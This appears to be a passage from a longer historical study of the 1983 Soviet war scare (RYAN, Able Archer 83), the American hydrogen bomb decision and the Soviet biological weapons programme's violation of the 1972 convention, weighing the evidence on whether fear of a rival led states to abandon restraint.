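In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union ran RYAN (a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack"), an effort to detect preparations for an American nuclear attack. Unlike the president in the earlier examples, Soviet leaders had no estimate of how often its warnings were wrong. In November 1983, while Soviet intelligence officers abroad were looking for signs of such an attack, NATO rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83.

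Some historians believe that Soviet leaders thought NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Others believe that they watched it calmly. There is good evidence that the leaders were afraid of the United States and that they put some forces on alert, but very little that they came close to striking. Popular accounts often fail to separate these three claims.

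### What Moscow told its officers to look for

On 25 March 1981 Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, gave his officers a new objective, "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", especially preparations for a nuclear strike. He repeated it on 25 May, with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in the audience. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, published both speeches from KGB files in Ukraine. Until then, historians had relied mainly on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence and defected in 1985. The speeches support much of his account, although the May speech does not use the name RYAN.

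In February 1983 KGB headquarters sent its stations detailed instructions. It expected the West to prepare an attack in great secrecy, perhaps under the guise of manoeuvres or training. It set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to find out where government leaders would go in a war, locate shelters, check how much blood the blood banks held, and watch the heads of churches and banks. They were also to watch the people who would decide on a nuclear attack and the places that stored the weapons. They had to report on some of these tasks at least every two weeks.

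The instructions said that early warning would give the Soviet Union more time to take "retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive takes that phrase to mean a pre-emptive strike. It could also mean moving leaders into shelters and preparing missiles to fire back.

Gordievsky smuggled the instructions out. Jones (2013) notes in *The 1983 War Scare* that the published version reproduces only the first page in Russian and gives the rest in English translation. But in October 1983 Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told his East German counterpart, Markus Wolf, that some officers abroad had to report every two weeks, which matches the document.

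RYAN also included a computer program that compared Soviet and American strength. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), the program was supposed to show when the Soviet Union had weakened so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that it used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors and put Soviet power by 1984 at 45% of American power. A falling score is an argument for preventive action, since it measures decline and not whether an attack is imminent. The officers counting lit windows in Washington were looking for signs of an imminent attack, which would be grounds for pre-emptive action.

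In 1984 the KGB sent its East German allies *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, a catalogue of political, military, intelligence, civil defence and economic signs. Some would be hard to explain without a grave crisis, but others also occur in ordinary life.

| Area | Hard to explain in peacetime | Easy to explain in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Political | The president and his family move to a nuclear shelter | Many official cars are parked at the White House |
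| Military | Nuclear weapons leave storage for their units | Soldiers have their leave restricted |
| Intelligence | Western embassies in Moscow suddenly destroy their papers | Police watch Soviet citizens more closely |
| Civil defence | The evacuation of civilians begins | A large museum closes, perhaps for repairs |
| Economic | Civilian airlines hand over aircraft to the military | Banks move money to Switzerland |

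Western services used similar lists. Jones notes that by 1985 the CIA was compiling its own indicators of a Warsaw Pact attack. US Army training materials suggest that someone counting pizza deliveries to the Pentagon in January 1991 could have predicted the attack on Iraq.

### Why an attack seemed possible

NATO planned to start deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983. Andropov, who had succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982, told the West German politician Hans-Jochen Vogel that the missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Missiles fired from the United States would take about thirty. The United States gave the Pershing II's range as 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, but Soviet specialists estimated 2,500 kilometres, which was long enough. In October 1983 the defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues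 that the missiles were for a "decapitation strike", an attack that could kill the Soviet leaders before they ordered retaliation.

NATO was deploying new American missiles in response to Soviet SS-20s that could hit Western Europe, which made this a security dilemma. Moscow did not see the two deployments as equivalent. Mark Palmer, a Soviet specialist at the State Department, observed that the American missiles could hit the Soviet Union, while the SS-20s could not hit the United States.

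In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shield the United States from ballistic missiles. *The War Scare That Wasn't*, by the historian Simon Miles (2020), reports that Warsaw Pact leaders feared accurate new American missiles would destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and the shield would stop the rest. Together these would give the United States a decisive capability, but Reagan himself thought the shield might take twenty years or more.

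American forces also set out to make the Soviet Union feel vulnerable. In 1981 a fleet of 83 ships evaded Soviet ocean surveillance. In April and May 1983 three aircraft carrier groups, with about 40 ships, exercised in the Pacific, and naval aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site in the Kuril Islands. According to an internal history by the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, such actions "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did".

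The senior Soviet commanders had come of age in the Second World War and remembered the German surprise attack of 1941. A Czechoslovak intelligence officer who worked with the KGB on RYAN and was a CIA source said his Soviet counterparts were obsessed with the parallel to 1941. Benjamin Fischer, a CIA historian, concluded that Soviet fears, "while exaggerated, were scarcely insane".

### How RYAN could raise false alarms

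According to *Air & Space Forces Magazine*, RYAN's basic design was flawed because the KGB had in effect decided that a Western first strike was likely and sent officers to find facts that supported this. The 1984 catalogue lists hundreds of signs that an attack was coming but none that it was not.

Many signs were also ambiguous. A blood drive might mean that a government expected casualties, or that a hospital was short of blood. The KGB's catalogue was inconsistent about military exercises. Some entries list unusual staff activity as a sign only if it is not part of a large NATO exercise. Another describes an exercise as a possible pretext for keeping troops ready. An analyst could therefore use the same exercise to dismiss a sign or to treat it as evidence of a planned attack.

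Gordievsky wrote that KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. An officer in London might think a rumour was nonsense, but headquarters would still receive it as a report from London. If several stations passed on the same rumour, they could seem to confirm one another.

A long list of indicators easily produces false alarms. Suppose a station watches twenty independent indicators, each with a *false alarm rate* of 5%, meaning that it appears in 5% of fortnights when nobody is preparing an attack. The chance that none of them appears in a peaceful fortnight is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the station will see at least one sign of war in about 64% of peaceful fortnights. In a peaceful year of 26 reports, about 17 will contain at least one false alarm.

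Such a report should hardly worry anyone. If the chance of an attack in a given fortnight is one in 1,000, and a real attack would always set off at least one indicator, then seeing an indicator raises the chance only to about one in 640. A reader in Moscow who thought the indicators were rare in peacetime would be much more frightened.

Analysts can guard against false alarms by waiting for several signs at once. If the signs were independent, three or more of the twenty would appear by chance in only 7.5% of fortnights, or about twice a year. But one event can trigger several signs. A terrorist bombing abroad could fill the White House car park, keep officials at their desks overnight, interrupt holidays and put extra guards on public buildings. A large military exercise would trigger even more. Several signs together are therefore weaker evidence than the calculation implies, especially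 during an exercise.

The KGB kept RYAN going until 1991, long after relations had improved. In October 1986 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik to discuss deep cuts in nuclear weapons. That month's RYAN report, *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), listed the NATO consultations after the meeting among the signs of a surprise attack.

### Able Archer 83

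Every autumn NATO held a series of exercises called Autumn Forge, which ended with Able Archer. In 1983 the series included an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. During Able Archer, from 7 to 11 November, staff at NATO headquarters practised moving from conventional to nuclear war. In their scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons. NATO responded with nuclear strikes on cities in Eastern Europe and, when these failed to stop the invasion, with an all-out attack.

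Parts of the exercise could have alarmed someone listening in. Commands moved to an alternate war headquarters and practised new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and participants several times referred to B-52 bomber flights as "strikes". The National Security Council kept Reagan, the vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to try to show that it was only a rehearsal.

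In *War Scare*, an exchange of letters, Jones and Barrass (2017) disagree about whether Able Archer 83 involved more than headquarters staff. Nate Jones, who edited a book of documents on the exercise, cites reports from American troops who took missiles out to sites in the woods. Gordon Barrass, a former member of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, replies that none of these reports can be dated to the exercise. The missiles would also have been older Pershing 1As, which could not reach the Soviet Union. The first Pershing IIs, the weapons Soviet leaders most feared, became operational only in December, so they were not yet available for a surprise attack.

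Gordievsky is the main source for the claim that the exercise caused panic. He recalled that on 8 or 9 November KGB headquarters sent an urgent telegram reporting an alert at American bases, and he concluded that Moscow feared the countdown to war had begun. Nobody has found the telegram in an archive, and KGB officers stationed in Washington at the time do not remember it. The historian Mark Kramer suggests that KGB officers passed on unfounded rumours about the exercise and that Gordievsky misinterpreted them. According to Fischer, the British questioned Gordievsky about 150 times after his defection and found no significant inaccuracies. He may have reported honestly what he saw in London but misjudged what leaders in Moscow thought.

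### Whether Soviet leaders were afraid

On 11 July 1981, seven weeks after his second speech on RYAN, Andropov told Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He said Americans were not building factories and palaces to see them destroyed, and that they wanted enough military superiority to put the Soviet Union in check and then declare checkmate without a fight. He added, "Maybe I am wrong."

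The National Security Archive cites this conversation as evidence that Andropov thought an attack was at least possible. Miles cites it as evidence that he thought American leaders understood the risks of war. Andropov himself described the fear of a decisive capability. That fear gives a leader good reason to build missiles and watch his rival closely, but little reason to expect an attack on a particular night.

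In June 1983 Andropov warned Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador to Moscow, that war might come through miscalculation. Harriman thought the worry was real. But Andropov had a reason to sound worried in front of foreigners. In August he told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that "diplomatic propaganda actions" should help to stop the Pershing II deployment.

His secret speeches to the KGB are better evidence of fear, because they could not influence Western voters. The same is true of an article in the General Staff's confidential journal about NATO's 1983 exercises. It repeated Ustinov's warning, published in the newspaper *Pravda* eight days after Able Archer, that such exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for an attack. Secret warnings could still serve the KGB's interests, because RYAN made it more important. Andrian Danilevich,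 a senior strategist on the General Staff, later said that the KGB may have overstated the tension because it exaggerated what it did not understand.

Officials in different parts of the Soviet government remembered the threat of war differently. Danilevich recalled frightening situations in 1983 but no sense of an immediate threat. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then deputy chief of the General Staff, thought the United States might one day start a war but did not think one was imminent. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the party's defence department, called the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and said that his colleagues organised night shifts so that someone was always on duty. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, wrote that Andropov was probably the only leader he had served who believed an attack could come at any moment.

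Even a frightened leader may not have believed RYAN's reports. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the Advisory Board's view that Soviet leaders were "highly dependent" on the computer model. But Miles finds that RYAN was still a research project in November 1983. The KGB ran it from a research institute, and Kryuchkov told the East Germans a month before Able Archer that the central decisions about it had yet to be made. The KGB settled on a final list of 292 indicators only in 1986. Wolf considered the whole effort a "burdensome waste of time".

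This is strong evidence that nobody would have launched missiles on the computer's advice, but weaker evidence about the reports from KGB stations, which could alarm a reader in Moscow without passing through a computer. Miles also relies heavily on East German and Czechoslovak documents because the KGB's main archives are closed. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* points out that the East German files on RYAN do not discuss Able Archer 83.

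### Whether Soviet forces went on alert

Both sides of the dispute agree that some Soviet forces raised their readiness. According to the Advisory Board, air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet aircraft flew many more reconnaissance missions than during earlier exercises. Helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Viktor Yesin, then an officer at the headquarters of the Soviet missile forces, recalled that his forces and others went on "combat alert" and received news of the exercise every six to eight hours. Akhromeyev denied there was a general alert.

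Historians disagree about the dates and about what they imply.

| Event | Dates in November 1983 |
|---|---|
| Soviet General Staff raises the alert level of some forces (Barrass) | From 2 November |
| Soviet air forces suspend all but intelligence flights (Jones and colleagues) | 4–10 November |
| Anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution | 7 November |
| Able Archer 83 | 7–11 November |
| Warsaw Pact alert ends (Miles) | 9 November |

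Miles argues that the alert ended on the day the exercise scenario moved to nuclear use. Leaders who feared that the exercise concealed a nuclear attack would hardly have relaxed then. But elsewhere in the same article he dates the nuclear part of the exercise to 7–11 November, and Barrass also has it starting on the 7th. If so, the alert overlapped with at least two days of it, which weakens the argument somewhat. An early end to the alert still suggests that commanders did not expect an attack before the exercise finished.

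The alert may have had other causes. Officers in some missile bunkers heard that the reason was the 7 November holiday, when an enemy might hope to catch them off guard. The Warsaw Pact also routinely responded to large NATO exercises with shows of readiness. American analysts argued in 1984 that a government expecting an attack would have alerted more than selected air units. The Advisory Board answered that the analysts had never worked out what precautions a frightened Soviet government would take. Some intelligence officials told the Board that Moscow might have kept the alert small to be better prepared without provoking NATO.

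### Whether they came close to striking

The National Security Archive, which regards the war scare as real and dangerous, finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Yesin said his forces never came close to firing. He and his colleagues knew that NATO was holding an exercise, although they could not completely rule out an attack. The Advisory Board thought some Soviet forces were preparing "to preempt or counterattack", but forces preparing to counterattack may not intend to strike first.

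Soviet doctrine required the Politburo to be involved in a pre-emptive strike. Miles reports that the Politburo discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the Able Archer exercise, on 15 November. Those who believe the war scare was real reply that Andropov was gravely ill and governed from his hospital bed, so the important conversations might have taken place there. But the Politburo had held an emergency meeting without him in September, after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner, and his bodyguards later said that he received no emergency visits during Able Archer.

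Several Soviet officials said after the Cold War that they had never heard of Able Archer. Jones cautions that this means little, because many of them knew the exercises as Autumn Forge. Akhromeyev did not remember Able Archer but considered Autumn Forge one of NATO's most dangerous exercises.

The Soviet military had better sources than RYAN indicators such as blood banks. It listened to the hourly test signal on NATO's network for nuclear orders and, according to Gelii Batenin of the General Staff, believed it would recognise a real order. East German military intelligence knew the exercise's scenario in advance and noted that it did not reflect NATO's view of the actual situation. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war. He has given conflicting accounts of how Moscow reacted, and in 2015 he said the Soviets had been completely convinced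 the exercise was a cover for an attack. The historian Vojtech Mastny, like Kramer and Miles, rejects the idea that a strike was near.

Soviet leaders had received a much more direct warning on 26 September, when their satellites reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the General Staff accepted his decision at once. If its officers had been expecting an attack, they would probably have questioned him. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that this incident may reveal more than Able Archer does about how stable the confrontation was. If Soviet leaders never mistook the exercise for an attack, it cannot show how they would have behaved if they had believed one was coming.

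The alarm threshold helps explain why frightened leaders might raise an alert but not attack. A small chance of attack can justify an alert because it does little harm if the warning is false, whereas a nuclear strike on a false warning would start the war it was meant to prevent.

An alert can still frighten the other side. Leonard Perroots, the chief American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert during Able Archer and advised against raising American readiness in response. The Advisory Board thought the officers in charge had acted correctly but on instinct, because nobody had told them Soviet leaders might be afraid. If the officers had matched the alert, Soviet observers would have seen real preparations during a nuclear exercise.

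### What restraint the Soviet Union abandoned

No treaty ended because of a RYAN warning, but fear did make Soviet forces less restrained about firing on aircraft that entered their airspace. According to the National Security Archive, after the mock bombing run over the Kurils in April 1983, Andropov ordered his forces to shoot down any aircraft that entered Soviet territory. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed off course with 269 people on board. The National Security Agency's history concludes that Soviet controllers mistook it for an American reconnaissance aircraft and, given the paranoia since April, could not let it pass. This resembles Schelling's example of the seagull.

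On 24 November, two weeks after Able Archer, the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down the next foreign aircraft to stray into their airspace. Leaders who had just been through a nuclear scare might have been expected to make the rules stricter.

The Soviet Union had also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. General Valentin Varennikov recalled that in its own large exercise in 1983, Zapad, the armed forces rehearsed a pre-emptive strike for the first time since the Second World War. They were to strike if they had reliable information that the enemy's leaders had decided on a surprise attack. The armed forces were preparing for a situation in which they might break the promise, but they did not break it.

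Late in November the Soviet government openly ended a moratorium it had declared on deploying more SS-20s against Western Europe. Reagan had already accused it of violating the moratorium. The government was responding to the Pershing II deployment, which it knew about without secret intelligence because NATO had announced it in 1979 and the West German parliament had just approved it.

### How Washington dismissed the fear, and how Reagan responded

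American intelligence agencies first took up the question in a formal estimate in May 1984. They stated strongly that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". They argued that the talk of war was propaganda meant to discredit American policy and encourage peace movements abroad. But they admitted that they knew little about the leaders' state of mind and had not studied in detail how Moscow might have seen recent NATO exercises. In August they repeated their conclusion in almost the same words. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the May estimate, later said that the Soviets had just been "rattling their pots and pans".

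The British government was more worried. That spring Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, asked her ministers how to remove the danger that the Soviet Union would misjudge Western intentions and overreact. Her ambassador took the matter to the State Department, where an official had prepared a sceptical briefing intended to "discourage the British". Some Americans distrusted the warning because they suspected that the Foreign Office was using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles.

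In June 1984 William Casey, the director of the CIA, sent Reagan a different assessment by his warning staff. It reported that the Soviet Union had stopped sending soldiers to help with the harvest, converted tractor factories to make tanks and kept conscripts in service for longer. Because these measures were expensive, they were better evidence of fear than speeches, although a government planning aggression might also have taken them. Reagan called the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous.

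The Advisory Board thought that analysts who knew the United States would not start a war had often made the error of assuming that Soviet leaders knew it too. The Board wanted estimates to set out each plausible explanation of Soviet behavior, with its probability and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have thought that propaganda was the most likely explanation. But dismissing a real fear of attack could have been far more dangerous than taking propaganda seriously.

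Reagan began to take Soviet fear of an attack seriously before his agencies did. On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, discussed forming a small group of experts to help open channels to Moscow. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory televised address on relations with the Soviet Union. Still unsure how real the fear was, he asked his ambassador in Moscow in March whether Soviet leaders really feared the United States or were only "huffing and puffing", but no record of the answer has turned up.

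Torigian notes that Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare, accurate or not, helped persuade him to seek a more stable relationship. The belief was probably not his only reason. The diary entry does not mention Able Archer, and both governments had already been looking for ways to improve relations. Reagan changed his tone more than his weapons programmes. The first Pershing IIs became operational on schedule that December, and work on SDI continued.

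## Have states given up restraint because of what they believed about a rival?

The Soviet alert of 1983 did not end any agreement. In four other cases, leaders who feared a rival's weapons had to decide whether to build a new weapon of their own, cheat on a treaty or attack the rival's nuclear sites. Four questions help separate fear from ambition in each case: what restraint was in force or on offer, what the leaders believed about the rival, whether they expected gains of their own, and what the rival was really doing. None of these cases is a clean example of defensive defection, in which fear of the rival is the only reason for giving up restraint.

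### The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, started a secret argument in Washington about the "super", or hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms to release energy. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat light atoms until they fuse, and adding more fuel can make the explosion larger. Neither country had a hydrogen bomb yet, and no treaty covered such weapons. The only proposal for restraint came from scientists inside the American government.

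The scientists sat on the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, which advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. At the end of October 1949, they considered whether the United States should start an all-out effort to build the super. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought such an effort had a better than even chance of success within five years, and that the bomb would be some hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones. All eight members present opposed the effort, though the committee asked in the same report for more atomic bombs for use on the battlefield.

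Six of the eight wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build the super, which they thought might become a weapon of genocide. They also argued that the country would lose little by holding back. An American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and the Soviets might well fail to build the weapon within a decade. If they did build and use it, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with the super. In terms of the threshold formula, the six thought that L and l were nearly equal, so building the super would prevent little of the harm.

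The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to make restraint conditional. They suggested that Truman declare the weapon ethically wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because the committee had concluded that nobody could be confident of a design without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought other countries would very probably detect a test from a distance, as American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test. If a signatory cheated, the United States would still have its atomic bombs. At Oppenheimer's security clearance hearing in 1954, Fermi recalled his view that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (reprinted in Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

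### What the bomb's advocates wanted

McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed the debate in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. The first recorded proposal for an intensive effort came on 5 October 1949 from Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, who called it "the way to stay ahead". In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss supported the same recommendation with the more defensive argument that it was unwise to renounce unilaterally any weapon that an enemy could reasonably be expected to have.

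The military leadership also gave both kinds of reason. In a memorandum of 23 November, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They also wanted it as an offensive weapon of unmatched power, which would give their war plans more flexibility. One hydrogen bomb could replace several atomic bombs and would probably make better use of scarce uranium.

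In *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President*, a letter, Senator Brien McMahon warned that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. He wrote that dropping half a dozen supers (hydrogen bombs) on an opponent's largest industrial areas would free hundreds of atomic bombs for attacks on air and sea bases. The opponent could then do little in return, and the attacker might escape with comparatively little injury. McMahon feared that the Soviet Union would do this to the United States. He also wanted the United States to have much the same decisive capability, because he thought the super might be its only way to win a war.

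McMahon had three objections to a pledge without inspection:

- It would abandon the American position of the previous three years, which was that only strict international control could make atomic disarmament safe. The Soviet Union could make tritium, a form of hydrogen that the bomb would need, in dozens of small reactors that inspectors would struggle to find.
- Detection might be unreliable. The blast of a full-sized bomb would be hard to miss, but experts had told him that distant instruments would not pick up traces of the hydrogen fuel.
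- Knowing that the Soviets were close would be useless if the United States was too far behind to catch up.

The last objection would apply even if detection were perfect. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later tested it by comparing the two countries' hydrogen bomb programmes. He concluded that the United States would have had time to build an equivalent weapon even if it had waited until the first Soviet hydrogen bomb test to start. Bundy finds the technical argument persuasive but thinks any president who let the Soviets go first would have suffered severe political damage. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, a later article based on the declassified report, also judges that Oppenheimer's committee was basically correct.

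Unlike Truman, York knew how the Soviet programme had turned out. As McMahon pointed out, American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years. If Truman had relied on the committee's suggestion of a decade, he would also have been wrong, since the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb in less than four years.

### Truman's question

Truman sought advice from Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defence; and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and opposed the weapon. Acheson spent an hour and a half with Oppenheimer and came away baffled. His aide Gordon Arneson, in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, recalled Acheson asking, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?"

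That was a good reply to the six scientists who wanted an unconditional promise, but it did not answer Fermi and Rabi, who wanted the Soviet Union to make the same promise and expected to detect a violation. Bundy found no evidence that Acheson studied their proposal, and no record that anyone asked either physicist to explain it. The officials who prepared the papers kept to the concerns of their own agencies, and secrecy prevented a public debate. Oppenheimer had warned a State Department official that any arms control plan looser than the existing American one would cause too much dissent to be approved in time.

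Truman had other reasons to hurry. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told him that McMahon's committee was preparing to act on the question itself and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". McMahon hinted that Congress might react badly to a refusal. By 19 January 1950 Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' position made good sense.

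The three advisers met Truman on 31 January for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When the advisers said yes, he replied that in that case "we have no choice". He announced the same day that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

Truman had asked only about Soviet ability, not whether the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did, or how much the United States would lose by waiting for evidence of a test. If a rival's breakthrough is certain, the probability no longer matters in the threshold formula, and the choice depends on whether L is larger than l. The scientists thought having the bomb would make little difference, while the Joint Chiefs thought it would make a large one. A pledge might also have made the breakthrough less likely, but nobody raised that possibility with Truman.

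### What the Soviet Union was doing

Truman's advisers were right that the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the Russian physicist German Goncharov, traces Soviet interest to 1945, when a physicist suggested using an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms and spies began to report American work on the same idea. The table compares the two programmes. Its later Soviet dates come from Goncharov's companion article, *The Race Accelerates*.

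| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Physicists make the first calculations | |
| 1946 | | A small group begins theoretical work |
| 1948 | Plans call for a hydrogen bomb by about 1958 | The government orders feasibility studies |
| January–February 1950 | Truman announces that work will continue | The government orders a one-megaton bomb by 1954 |
| November 1952 | First multimegaton test | |
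| August 1953 | | Test of a bomb of about 400 kilotons |
| November 1955 | | Test of a much more advanced, two-stage bomb |

Fear of the rival also drove the Soviet programme. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of the "super", the American design for a hydrogen bomb. Stalin and his colleagues took it as direct evidence that the United States might be about to make major advances. In June they ordered physicists to study whether it was possible to build a hydrogen bomb and more advanced atomic bombs, and set up a new group that included Andrei Sakharov. But the Americans had no crash programme at the time. The main design Fuchs described did not work, as Soviet physicists established when they gave up their own version around the beginning of 1954.

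Truman's announcement seems to have accelerated the Soviet work. A conference of Soviet weapons scientists had recommended next steps in June 1949, but Goncharov reports that Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the project, made no new administrative decisions until the day Truman spoke. A committee took up the hydrogen bomb within four days, and the government had set deadlines by the end of February. The American tests of 1952 and 1954 had a similar effect. After the 1954 test, Goncharov writes, Soviet physicists realised that an effective design must exist, and they found it within about two months.

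The American decision therefore helped to create the danger it was meant to guard against, although the Soviet programme would have gone on without it. It is much less clear that Stalin would have accepted a pledge. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity. Bundy criticizes both governments for not even exploring the idea, which could have worked only before the first test, but he does not claim that Stalin would have agreed.

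Truman and Acheson appear to have acted mainly from fear, but the Joint Chiefs and McMahon also wanted the hydrogen bomb for the advantages it would bring in a war. Truman's government may have preferred that neither side have the bomb, but it never made the offer that would have shown this.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Britain had already proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. American and Soviet negotiators had removed the British draft's provision for on-site inspections and its ban on research.

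*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. The Soviet Union was therefore already planning to cheat in secret when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention a few months later. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

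Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, draws on interviews that he and Leitenberg held with former weapons scientists. All those who had worked in the secret laboratories had attended briefings where KGB officers told them that the Americans were cheating too and still developing biological weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism.

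In August 1972 a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories. Its leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials could dismiss whatever the delegation saw by saying that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. The visit could not disprove that claim, and neither could any treaty procedure without inspections.

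The briefings show what the government told its scientists, which may not be what the leaders believed. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services must have known the American programme had closed, but may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence often gave the General Staff inflated figures for American forces, and the General Staff used them to get money from the Politburo. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never identified a possible site for a secret programme in the United States.

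### The American deception

American agencies told the Soviet Union that the United States was cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the United States. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the offensive biological programme continued in secret. Leitenberg calls this deception "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of it only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

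The messages therefore reached Moscow in the two years before the Central Committee's decision, when they could have done the most harm. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, looked for evidence of their effect. He found a Soviet archive index that referred to a secret decree of August 1967, which reviewed American chemical and biological weapons work and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. The decree remained closed. The index entry shows that Soviet leaders responded to what they believed about the American programme, but that programme was real in 1967.

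In their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to the Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told a congressional committee that, judging from his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both conclusions can be true if the false reports increased the work on anthrax within a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

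Neither conclusion is secure. The Central Committee papers that Leitenberg obtained never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, at least fifteen years after the decision. Most of the scientists he and Zilinskas interviewed had worked in the civilian part of the programme, where even managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made such decisions. The Soviet documents from 1971 are still secret.

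### Scientists and generals who wanted the programme

The Soviet Union began developing biological weapons in 1928, when no other country had a programme. By the late 1960s the work was going so badly that military commanders considered ending it. Many thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind, because the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and Khrushchev to suppress genetics.

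Zilinskas credits two men with saving the programme. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted and politically ambitious biochemist. He saw that Western scientists were learning to alter genes, and he wanted money for Soviet biology to catch up. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the country needed the new techniques for biological weapons. He is said to have modelled the letter on an earlier appeal to Stalin for an atomic bomb. Colleagues remembered him saying that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several scientists said he had no personal interest in biological weapons.

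The other was Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, who could answer the officers who wanted to close it by saying that the Americans had hidden a programme of their own in universities and companies. He may also have believed this. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons" that would harm only people of certain ancestries. In the Soviet Union such an article would have meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers could easily have assumed that the same was true in the United States.

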